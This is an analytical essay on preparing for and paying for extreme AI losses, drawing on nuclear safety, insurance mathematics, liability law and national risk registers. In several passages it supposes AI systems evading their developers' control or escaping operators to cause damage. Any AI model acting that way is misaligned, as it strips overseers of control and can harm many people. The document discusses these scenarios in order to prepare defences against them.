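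The operator of Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's east coast, had prepared for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the site and stopped nearly all the generators. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down.

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had protection against an earthquake and against a loss of outside power, but flooding from the 2011 tsunami disabled most of its backup generators at once. In 2008, the operator's own staff had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but managers doubted the assumptions behind the figure and did not strengthen the defences in time. Better scenarios would not have helped unless someone had also been obliged to act on them.

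In 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for external events beyond their design basis. Operators bought portable pumps and generators, fitted connection points for them, and stored them where one event was unlikely to destroy them all. The industry also set up two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, that can deliver more equipment within 24 hours.

A portable pump cools a reactor in the same way whether a flood, an earthquake or something nobody has thought of stopped the installed pumps. The operator has to know which functions must continue, but does not have to predict what will interrupt them. The approach works only if staff can reach the equipment and connect it in time, so it would not help in an accident that destroyed the reactor within minutes.

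Anthropic's security tests had a similar weakness, because they relied on the test machines having no internet connection. A second barrier, such as test accounts that could not act on outside systems, might have limited the damage however the machines came to be connected.

### Two estimates of reactor accidents

Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a serious accident by listing the faults that could start one and tracing the failures that might follow from each. Insurers selling cover to the same plants had to make their own estimate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares the two estimates. According to a 1981 analysis of premiums that it cites, insurers put the frequency of serious damage to a reactor core at about one in 400 reactor-years. The government study's figure was one in 20,000, 50 times lower. A 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure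 more accurate.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania also supports the higher frequency. American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then. The chance of at least one such accident in that time is 71% if the frequency is one in 400 reactor-years, and 2.5% if it is one in 20,000.

Wood infers insurers' estimates from their premiums, using a method that Herbert Denenberg, a former Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, presented in 1973. Insurers charged $1,000 a year for each million dollars of cover between $40 million and $95 million. About 58% of premiums was available to pay claims, so insurers would break even if they paid out on that layer once in about 1,700 reactor-years. For a loss the size of Three Mile Island's, which led to $25 million in claims, they would break even at one payout in 1,060 reactor-years. Both rates are lower than one in 400, but they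 refer to payouts of a particular size, and a damaged core does not always cause large claims.

The Reactor Safety Study implied a frequency of one in 33,000 for the same $25 million loss. Wood concludes that the accident made this estimate implausible, while the insurers' estimate was off by only a factor of about two. The insurers' estimate was also too low, although US nuclear law since 1957 had assumed that insurers were too cautious.

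Wood sets out weaknesses in the inference from premiums. It assumes that insurers made no unusual profit, although they sold the cover jointly through pools, and that they charged nothing extra for bearing an uncertain risk. Above $40 million, the premium stopped falling, even though larger accidents should be rarer. The manager of the pools said no company would commit its money for less than $1,000 per million, so the figure of one in 1,700 may reflect a minimum price more than how likely insurers thought an accident was.

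A more serious flaw in the government study was that any accident sequence its analysts did not think of counted as having zero probability, so every omission lowered the total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later said it did not regard the study's overall estimate as reliable, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group. An AI developer that adds up the probabilities of the disasters on its own list will make the same error.

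We can learn little about the far tail from the insurers' success. They offered at most $95 million of cover, so they had no reason to work out whether the worst accident would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear incidents, found that the expected damage is infinite under its fitted Pareto law unless one sets a maximum. It also found that the distribution of damage changed significantly soon after Three Mile Island, so older accidents were a poor guide to newer ones, and AI systems change much faster than reactors do.

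### Risks that the British register leaves out

The criteria for a national risk register can exclude a potential disaster. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classified assessment behind the British register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, as well as those with a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year.

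The government's public documents support only part of this. According to its guide, officials look two years ahead for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, because these change quickly, and five years ahead for other risks. The guide's lowest likelihood band is "below 0.2%", with no lower limit. The classified assessment may have one, but the public scale does not show one.

A minimum probability of one in 100,000 would exclude some very large risks. Suppose an event that would kill everyone in Britain had a one-in-200,000 chance of happening each year. It would account for about 350 expected deaths a year but would not qualify for the assessment.

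As a matter of official policy, the register also excludes "highly unlikely extremes". Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event after officials have removed those extremes. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes the same approach for the 2023 edition. Removing the extremes keeps planning affordable, since no government can prepare for the worst conceivable version of 95 disasters. But when the tail is heavy, the extremes can be a large part of the risk. For the AI-agent firm with a tail index of 1.1, removing the worst one in 25,000 incidents would remove about 40% of the expected loss.

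Other governments, and earlier British ones, have chosen longer horizons. The UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2* describes an earlier national security assessment that looked 20 years ahead. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* combines a rating for the next five years with an outlook for the next 30. For AI, a longer horizon would give officials time to build defences before a danger arrived, but any probability they gave for events 20 years away would be close to a guess.

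The British register treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually causes harm, like climate change. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government kept all risks under review, that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that another government department had its own AI risk register (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

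Officials responsible for sudden risks must also show how AI could make them worse. For example, the 2026 guide notes that AI can automate cyberattacks and speed them up. This approach works for existing dangers that AI increases, but less well for an AI system that escapes its operators' control and causes serious damage within a week, because that would be an emergency and need an emergency plan. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the register's required likelihood estimates, short time horizon and treatment of AI as a chronic risk together exclude the scenarios that are hardest to anticipate.

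Listing a risk in the register does not guarantee good preparation. An influenza pandemic was the top risk from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as happened with Covid-19.

### Death and damage thresholds in AI law

AI laws in the United States define their most serious class of risk by the size of the harm. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried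 out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law sets no maximum probability for a catastrophe, so a developer can comply without showing that its risk is below any particular level.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That version barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

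A class of losses "over $1 billion" includes both a $1 billion loss and a $1 trillion loss. If losses follow a Pareto law with a tail index of 1.5, the average loss in the class is $3 billion. With an index of 0.8, the average is about $12 billion if no loss can exceed $1 trillion, and about $36 billion if the cap is $100 trillion. With an index of 0.8 and a cap far above $1 trillion, one loss in 250 would exceed $1 trillion, compared with one in about 32,000 with an index of 1.5.

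An open-ended top class does no harm if its threshold only decides who has to write a safety plan, because a developer whose model could cause a $1 trillion loss must write one anyway. It matters when an official uses the class to decide how strict safeguards should be or how much money to set aside. Adding classes at $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion would help, although the last one would still have no upper limit. A regulator could also ask for the estimated probability of exceeding each amount, which would give it several points on a frequency–severity curve instead of one label.

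Because the harm must come from a single incident, the thresholds leave out harm that builds up over many small ones. If criminals used a model to steal $200 from each of ten million people in separate frauds, the total would be $2 billion, but each fraud would be tiny. The thresholds also count only deaths, injuries and property. A model that helped somebody rig an election might do enormous harm without crossing any threshold.

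The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has no equivalent death toll or damage figure. Developers who sign the code define their own "systemic risk tiers", mainly by what a model can do, and must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. If a new model reaches the highest tier, the developer has to add another. Developers therefore can't run out of tiers, but the added tier describes a more capable model rather than a larger loss.

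According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for abilities that tests failed to reveal, improvements after the tests, and safeguards that users might get around. Developers can express a risk as a score such as "moderate", as a cell in a matrix, or as a probability distribution. One developer could report a "critical" risk and another a 1–5% chance of €1–5 billion in damage, and an official would have no reliable way to tell which was worse.

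### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most leading developers classify models by capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer requires extra safeguards. One example is the ability to give a novice useful help in making a biological weapon. Companies prefer such thresholds because testing what a model does is much easier than estimating how many people it might harm. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies apply them differently. Some stop development or release when a model reaches a threshold, while others use a series of thresholds, each with its own safety and security measures.

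A capability threshold does not measure how likely harm is, because the same model is more dangerous in a world with many would-be attackers and few defences. Koessler and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 that companies also define risk thresholds, which limit the probability of a given harm. Under their proposal, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then models how a capability could lead to harm, and finally sets the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed the limit.

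Suppose a developer decides that its model may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack with more than 1,000 deaths by at most one in 100,000. Without the model, each would-be attacker has a one-in-ten-million chance of success. If there are 50 such attackers a year, the developer could accept a model that triples each attacker's chance. With five attackers, it could accept a model that multiplies each one's chance by 21, but with 500, a 20% increase would reach the limit. Even with excellent tests of the model, the capability threshold would depend on the number of attackers, which only intelligence agencies can estimate.

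Because such estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to inform their decisions rather than determine them. They think the main benefit of risk thresholds is that they deal directly with harm to society, while a model's abilities are only a rough guide to it. A company also has to say in advance how much risk it will accept, which keeps it from looking at the estimate first and then deciding that the risk is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a company compare its biological and cyber safeguards and spend money where it does the most good.

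A fixed limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. One proposed remedy is to split a scenario into steps and ask different people about each. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, getting the material, growing it, preparing it for use, and releasing it. This makes it harder for one person to steer the result but does not remove a bias that all the assessors share. If each of five assessors gives half the true probability for their step, the product of their estimates is 32 times too low.

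Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that several basic questions about these thresholds were still open. Companies often leave out the safety margin that the European code requires. Many measure marginal risk, the risk a new model adds, but they disagree about the baseline. Some compare the new model with a world without AI, some with their own previous model and some with competitors' models. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last, and developers always compare it with the last, no single release looks alarming, but after 20 models the risk is nearly seven times the original level.

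There is no accepted rule for adding risks together. Suppose a developer accepts a yearly chance of one in 10,000 for each of four kinds of catastrophe. Its total is about one in 2,500. If ten developers do the same and their risks are separate, the total is about one in 250. US regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. They could do this because the limits shared a unit. Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI risks range from cyberattacks to discrimination, and it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

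Some developers now write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, with evidence for each step. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit a technology that changes as quickly as AI. A safety case can cover only the dangers its writers have identified, so a convincing one could create false confidence about the dangers they missed.

### Hazard analysis without probabilities

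Engineers in aviation, railways and defence use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for dangerous situations without estimating how likely they are. Mylius (2025) applies it to AI in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* and notes that the leading developers' safety frameworks describe expert workshops and discussions, but no systematic method for finding hazards.

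The analysis has four stages. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a map of the controllers of each part of the system, including people, software and AI agents, and the information each controller receives. Next, they ask how each command on the map could become unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command.

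For the firm with AI agents, one such command is the order to stop all of them. It can go wrong in four ways.

| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Two teams each assume that the other has stopped the agents |
| Giving it causes harm | The agents stop halfway through a transfer, and customers' money goes missing |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Staff restore the backup first, and the agents corrupt it before they stop |
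| It lasts for the wrong length of time | Staff restart the agents before anyone has fixed the fault |

In the first example, the agents and the stop button both work correctly, so testing either would not reveal the problem. The firm could fix it by putting one named person in charge, without knowing how often such confusion occurs.

Mylius describes a trial at Google that gives some evidence that the method is worth the effort. Two engineers spent five months analysing the reliability of a service part-time, and Google concluded that the same analysis, done earlier, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, and it concerns ordinary service failures, not catastrophes.

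STPA works for rare disasters because a missing safeguard is visible on the map even if it has never led to an accident. But it lists many possible problems without showing which are likely or how much damage each could do. A firm that cannot fix everything can start with the worst losses, but it still needs some idea of likelihood to choose between two safeguards against the same loss.

The analysis also depends on what people count as part of the system. A map of one company would miss a fault that spreads through its competitors. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, the map of its own controls no longer covers the copies. The remaining controls belong to others, such as laboratories that sell genetic material or banks that can block a payment, and the developer cannot make them act.

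## Insurance, liability and public backstops for losses beyond any policy limit

An insurer can pay for a loss that would ruin one customer because it collects premiums from many, and only a few of them claim in any year. This works for house fires and car crashes, but one AI catastrophe could cost more than insurers have ever collected in premiums for AI risks. Most proposals for covering such losses therefore also draw on money from AI developers, investors or taxpayers.

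### Why pooling fails for very heavy tails

Suppose an insurer covers n firms with independent losses, and the chance that a firm loses more than x in a year is cx^(-a) for large x, where a is the tail index. With a tail this heavy, a disastrous total almost always comes from one enormous claim. The chance that the total S exceeds a very large x is therefore close to n times the chance that a single firm's loss does:

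$$P(S > x) \approx n\,c\,x^{-a}$$

To survive all but a small share p of years, the insurer needs capital equal to the x at which this chance is p. Per policy, that is

$$\frac{x_p}{n} \approx \left(\frac{c}{p}\right)^{1/a} n^{\frac{1}{a}-1}$$

With a tail index of 2, a pool of 100 policies needs about a tenth as much capital per policy as one policy would need alone. With an index of 1, pooling doesn't change the capital needed per policy. With an index of 0.8, each policy needs about three times as much capital in the pool as it would alone.

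In the table, each firm has a 1% chance of an incident per year, and the insurer wants to be able to pay all claims in 999 years out of 1,000. The Pareto losses start at $1 million.

| Cost of an incident | Capital for one firm alone | Capital per firm in a pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, averaging $1 million | $2.3 million | $0.09 million |
| Pareto, tail index 2 | $3.2 million | $0.3 million |
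| Pareto, tail index 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Pareto, tail index 0.8 | $18 million | $56 million |

The formula assumes that policies pay every loss in full and that p is small enough for one claim to dominate the total. In less extreme years, if the index is above 2, the total behaves more like a bell curve, and the capital needed per policy beyond expected claims falls with the square root of the number of policies. Because real losses are finite, a large enough pool would work even with an index of 0.8, but only if the insurer could absorb the largest possible loss.

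Insurers avoid this problem by limiting what they pay. With a limit of $10 million per incident, the average payout is about $2.4 million if the index is 1.5 and $3.9 million if it is 0.8. The insurer can therefore set a reasonable premium without knowing the index precisely. But with an index of 0.8, about one incident in six costs more than the limit, and the firm or its victims bear the rest.

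A limit on each policy does not protect the insurer against accumulation, where one cause produces many claims. If a single claim has a standard deviation σ and any two policies have a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average claim is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If an insurer sells 10,000 policies with independent losses, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is 1% of σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss on a single policy. It rises to 22% of σ if the losses on each pair of policies have a correlation of 5%, and selling more policies would hardly reduce it.

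*The AI Resilience Challenge* (published 23 November 2026), a study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, distinguishes concentration from correlation. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, describes concentration as many firms relying on the same provider, and correlation as separate systems failing in similar ways because they share data, design or decision logic. For example, two lenders could use unrelated suppliers and still wrongly reject the same kinds of customer. An insurer that only checked for shared suppliers would miss the connection until claims or lawsuits arrived.

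The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out. It gives insurers a reason to look for correlation but does not provide a value for ρ.

### The market for AI cover

Most of the AI risk that insurers carry comes from "silent cover", meaning policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. Insurers may have to pay for these losses even though they never charged for them. In a survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous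 agents.

When policies are silent on AI, customers may also discover only after a loss that nobody will pay. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard, where vague wording could lead to disputes over several types of policy. The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM named four AI losses that involve different policies: payment fraud with a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms someone else, and an outage at a major AI provider. But *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) notes that the two firms did not publicly specify which policy would pay for which loss.

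According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies. WR Berkley's proposed wording covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could exclude claims over almost any modern product. AIG told a regulator it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Reuters reported in August 2026 that other insurers, including QBE, MSIG and Beazley, were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI.

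In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Allen (2026) sees insurance as a way to speed up AI adoption and proposes four policy interventions to build a robust American market for AI insurance. Demand seems strong. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, more than 90% of businesses said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Interest was highest among heavy users and firms that had already had serious incidents. This is a problem for insurers, because a policy that attracts mainly the riskiest customers needs a higher premium, which drives away the safer ones.

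The economic cost of missing insurance is much less certain. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that a lack of insurance could reduce US output by about $200 billion over a decade. It started from an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI could raise US output by up to 5.4%, and assumed that the gain is proportional to the country's institutional readiness. The estimate therefore depends on how much of that readiness the company attributes to insurance. The company, where *Underwriting the Agent Economy*'s lead author works, also has an interest in a larger insurance market.

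Dedicated AI policies exist, including cover at Lloyd's for losses from chatbot errors, but Trout and colleagues call them early and inconsistent. They think firms could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers shared incident data, agreed on definitions and tested customers' systems regularly. For now, though, they advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream model providers, so the policies would not cover the kind of loss most likely to hit thousands of firms at once. An insurer could enforce that exclusion only if its customers kept logs detailed enough to show whether the model or their own software was at fault.

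Firms have a reason to keep incidents quiet, because what they disclose can be used against them in court. Eastland (2026) reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that officials on President Trump's AI task force took up this problem in November. Easing liability might give insurers better data, but it would also reduce what a careless firm expects to pay.

Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could manage catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain. Larger losses would require money from other sources.

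### Developers' mutuals

Trout and colleagues propose that developers of frontier AI models form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, based partly on the nuclear industry. Each developer could contribute to a common fund and promise more if a disaster exhausted it. Developers understand the technology better than an outside insurer does, and each would have a reason to inspect the others because it would help pay for their mistakes.

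The developers' mutual insurer would not spread risk well. For five developers whose losses have a tail index of 0.8, pooling would raise the capital needed per developer by half. The developers also share suppliers and research methods, and an accident at one could frighten investors away from all of them just when the mutual asked them for more money. The mutual's main benefit would be its inspections, which would require competitors to show one another how their safeguards work.

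### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond moves part of a loss to investors. They pay a sum into a trust and receive interest above the usual rate. If a specified disaster occurs before the bond matures, the money in the trust goes to the insured party and the investors lose it. Because the money is already in the trust, the insured party does not have to rely on the investors' ability to pay.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* recommends catastrophe bonds because ordinary insurers lack a stable record of AI losses and could not pay for the largest ones. When the tail is heavy, the bonds have another advantage, which is that investors only have to estimate the probability that damage exceeds a set threshold and do not need the tail index beyond it. Suppose a $500 million bond pays out in full if an AI accident causes more than $10 billion in damage. If the chance of such an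 accident is 1% a year, the expected payout is $5 million a year, whether the accident costs $11 billion or $11 trillion.

Estimates of the probability may still differ. At 0.1%, the expected payout on the bond would be $500,000 a year, and at 5% it would be $25 million. Investors who cannot tell which estimate is right will charge for the uncertainty, so the bond's price would be a poor guide to the probability of disaster. Many investors buy hurricane bonds because hurricanes have little effect on share prices. AI bonds could be less attractive because an AI catastrophe could also cause a market crash.

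The contract also needs to define what triggers payment. If the trigger requires proof that AI caused the damage, payment could take years. A simpler trigger, such as a 72-hour outage of a named service, would allow quick payment but might not cover a disaster that took another form.

### Compulsory insurance

A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to make it guard against disasters that would bankrupt it many times over. Suppose a developer has $10 billion, and its model has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year and the developer's expected loss by $5 million. If it cost $50 million a year, a developer interested only in profit would not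 buy it.

Lawmakers could require developers to insure against harm to others before releasing a model. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, consider this requirement for the United States alongside strict liability, under which victims do not have to prove that the developer was careless. They would ease the rules for demonstrably safer technologies, such as future self-driving cars.

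The insurer would then have money at risk and could demand better safeguards. However, the safeguard in the example would pay for itself only if the developer and its insurer together had at least $100 billion at stake, which is more than private insurers could cover. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, but it would not make a developer take the full amount of a $1 trillion loss into account.

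People also disagree about whether insurers would improve safety. The Institute for Law & AI argues that they have good reason to, because safer customers make fewer claims and lower premiums attract more business. Insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and they later funded research on car crashes. The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers would price AI safety well. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes a similar argument based on cyber insurance, which critics still consider immature after two decades. Car insurers could learn what worked from millions of accidents, so their success is weak evidence that insurers could help prevent catastrophes that have never happened.

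*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a research memo, concludes that compulsory insurance would improve incentives for developers with little capital. It also lists problems that would remain, including damages beyond what anyone can pay, shocks that hit many customers at once, and unexpected changes in the law.

### Nuclear liability and the limits of a cap

American nuclear law requires reactor operators to carry insurance, makes them share losses above it, and caps their liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator bought the private insurance then available, and the federal government guaranteed a further layer. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) puts the private insurance at $50–65 million. Reactor owners now fund the further layer instead of the government. The table shows the arrangement for large reactors, with the amounts in force since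 January 2024.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Next | The owners of all large reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | about $15 billion |
| Anything more | Congress decides after the accident | no fixed amount |

Reactor owners pay their share only after an accident, in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. After a serious accident, operators give up the defence that they were not at fault, so victims can claim without first working out which supplier or contractor made the mistake.

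The $15 billion layer gives every owner a reason to care about the safety of the other plants, but a severe accident could still exceed it. Compensation after Fukushima has cost more than $50 billion. About one in nine accidents that used up the first layer would also use up the second, assuming a tail index of 0.65, which is in the middle of the range that Chen and Wang report for nuclear accidents.

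A liability cap weakens the incentive to be careful in the same way that bankruptcy does, because owners gain nothing from preventing damage above it. Lawmakers accepted this in 1957 because they wanted nuclear power and private companies would not build plants if they faced unlimited claims. A cap for AI would be harder to defend because companies are already building frontier models without one, so the public would give up some protection in return for investment that is happening anyway.

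### Tran on harms that cross borders

Tran uses "unbounded" mainly for harms that spread beyond national borders, even small ones. In one example, an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI, an American company, after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. In a more complicated case, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free American model, and the chatbot gives patients dangerous advice. A local court could probably hold the company responsible, but it is unclear what the American developer would owe.

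Tran argues that AI policy has focused on preventing harm and neglected who should pay for it afterwards. Tran looks for models in other fields. During the Covid-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault, even in countries with weak courts. In Europe, the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents provides at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together.

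Nuclear treaties direct all claims to the plant's operator, an arrangement called channelling. Germany and Austria objected during the drafting that this could protect others who had been negligent. Channelling is harder still for AI because the party closest to the victim may be a start-up with no money, while the developer of the underlying model may have had no control over how the start-up used it. Claims directed to the developer would at least reach somebody who can pay. But if anyone can download the model, the developer would be liable for copies it can no longer change or withdraw.

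Borders and time limits also leave gaps. Until the late 1980s, a country under the Paris Convention did not automatically have to compensate victims in countries that had joined the Vienna Convention, and China belongs to neither. The Paris rules generally give victims ten years to claim for property damage and, in many countries, thirty for personal injury. An AI harm that builds up slowly could take longer to recognise. Tran doubts that rivals such as the United States and China would agree on a common fund, and deliberately proposes no specific one. Tran identifies the gaps in national law but does not show how much money a fund would need.

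### Punitive damages for uninsurable risk

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed making developers pay for the risk of harms that no court could compensate afterwards. If an AI system nearly caused a catastrophe but did only limited damage, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened. The developer would pay for the uninsurable risk while the company still existed and had money.

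Let K be the compensable harm that a developer should expect from a model, and U the uninsurable harm. If a victim suffers damage D, the developer pays

$$D\left(1+\frac{U}{K}\right)$$

On average, the developer pays K + U, the full expected harm. Suppose its model has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm from the catastrophe, U, is $100 million. The model also has a one-in-100 chance of causing a $50 million accident that reveals the same weakness, so the expected harm from the accident, K, is $500,000. After such an accident, the developer would pay $50 million in compensation and $10 billion in punitive damages. A developer that expected this would spend up to about $100 million to remove the weakness before release.

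The proposal does not need a catastrophe to happen first, and it gives developers a reason to prevent even harm they would not survive. But the court has to estimate U, and experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand. If the true chance were one in 100 million, the right punitive award would be $10 million. If the mean loss were infinite, no finite award would be correct.

Some developers could not pay $10 billion either. The method works better when warning accidents are small and frequent. If the same K came from $5 million accidents with a one-in-ten chance, each would bring a punitive award of $1 billion. The method fails for a catastrophe that gives no warning, such as one caused by a pathogen made successfully on the first attempt. A developer might prevent the warning accidents without reducing the larger risk, and would then escape payment unless courts noticed and raised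 the multiplier.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, but the example needs one of 200 times. Courts may consider the harm that conduct could have caused, but it is uncertain whether they would accept such a large multiple for a disaster that never happened.

### Terrorism insurance and a public backstop for AI

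Before September 2001, standard commercial policies in the United States covered terrorism (Hemenway, 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). After the attacks, insurers withdrew this cover. According to Trout and colleagues, this stopped major construction projects and grounded airlines until the government stepped in. Congress then created a backstop, a government promise to pay part of the largest losses, and required insurers to offer terrorism cover again.

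Under the current law, the backstop applies once insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays claims equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant types of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining claims, and the insurer pays the other 20%. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million. Once total losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor the insurers have to pay for the excess.

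Insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's terrorism backstop, though the government can recover some of the money later through a charge on policyholders. This subsidy probably does little harm, because an office owner has little influence over whether terrorists attack. An AI developer has much more influence over whether its model causes a disaster, so free protection would be more likely to make it careless. The government could charge developers according to their risk, but it would then need the same disputed estimates of the probability of disaster as everyone else.

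The terrorism programme would not pay for an AI accident, because an accident is not an act of terrorism. It is also not certain to be renewed when the current law expires at the end of 2027. By September 2026, the House had passed a renewal by 373 votes to 15, and a Senate committee had approved a different version (Recamara, 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*).

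A closer model may be the backstop for cyber losses that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, recommended to the US Treasury in May. FDD (2026) proposes a programme that starts when total losses pass a set level, leaves part of the loss with insurers, caps the government's payments and recovers money afterwards. The terrorism programme had to bring back cover that insurers had withdrawn, whereas FDD wants to support risks that insurers already accept. AI falls between the two, since most policies don't mention it and some insurers have so far only prepared to exclude it. FDD also finds that cyber insurance has not improved companies' security, which is a reason to attach safety conditions to an AI backstop from the start.

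Trout and colleagues argue for arranging a backstop before a disaster. They think an AI accident with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years if insurers withdrew, investors panicked and businesses stopped adopting AI. This is only a scenario, but insurers did withdraw quickly after the September 2001 attacks. Governments would probably have to help after a disaster anyway, and agreeing on terms beforehand would let them set conditions while developers still stood to gain from accepting them.

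Tran objects that public compensation is harder to justify as fair for AI harms than for vaccine injuries. Vaccines protect the public, so it is reasonable for the public to help compensate the few people they injure. AI developers mostly work for private profit, so a public guarantee could let them keep the gains while taxpayers cover the losses. The case for public money is stronger where the government itself uses the system or helped develop it.

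### Losses that money cannot repair

The Zurich study sorts AI risks by how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread. Existing insurance can in principle cover limited losses with clear causes. The study suggests that governments and insurers may have to share the cost of especially large systemic losses, and states that insurance cannot absorb all of them. Zurich's own *How do we navigate a safe AI transformation* also acknowledges that some risks remain beyond commercial insurance.

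A government could help pay for losses beyond a policy limit, but even an unlimited fund could only compensate survivors for losses that money can replace. No payment would bring back the dead or restore a population's lost power to remove its rulers, and after human extinction there would be nobody to pay or be paid.

Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but suggest that insuring correlated risks may help control the risk of extinction. If an insurer makes a developer restrict its agents' access to bank accounts and servers, the same restrictions could limit what an agent does after escaping human control. The benefit depends on whether the smaller losses share causes with the largest ones. An insurer that covers data theft has little reason to check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. An insurer that would pay at most $1 billion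 also has no more financial reason to prevent extinction than to prevent a $2 billion disaster.

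## Contingency plans that do not rest on a forecast

Unlike insurance, which pays after a loss has happened, a contingency plan is supposed to stop the loss from growing, so it has to be ready before anyone knows which loss is coming. Governments usually rely on forecasts, ranking risks by likelihood and impact and then planning for the ones at the top. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this works badly for AI, because experts' estimates of when AI will reach particular milestones differ by orders of magnitude, and even the most likely scenario will probably not happen as written.

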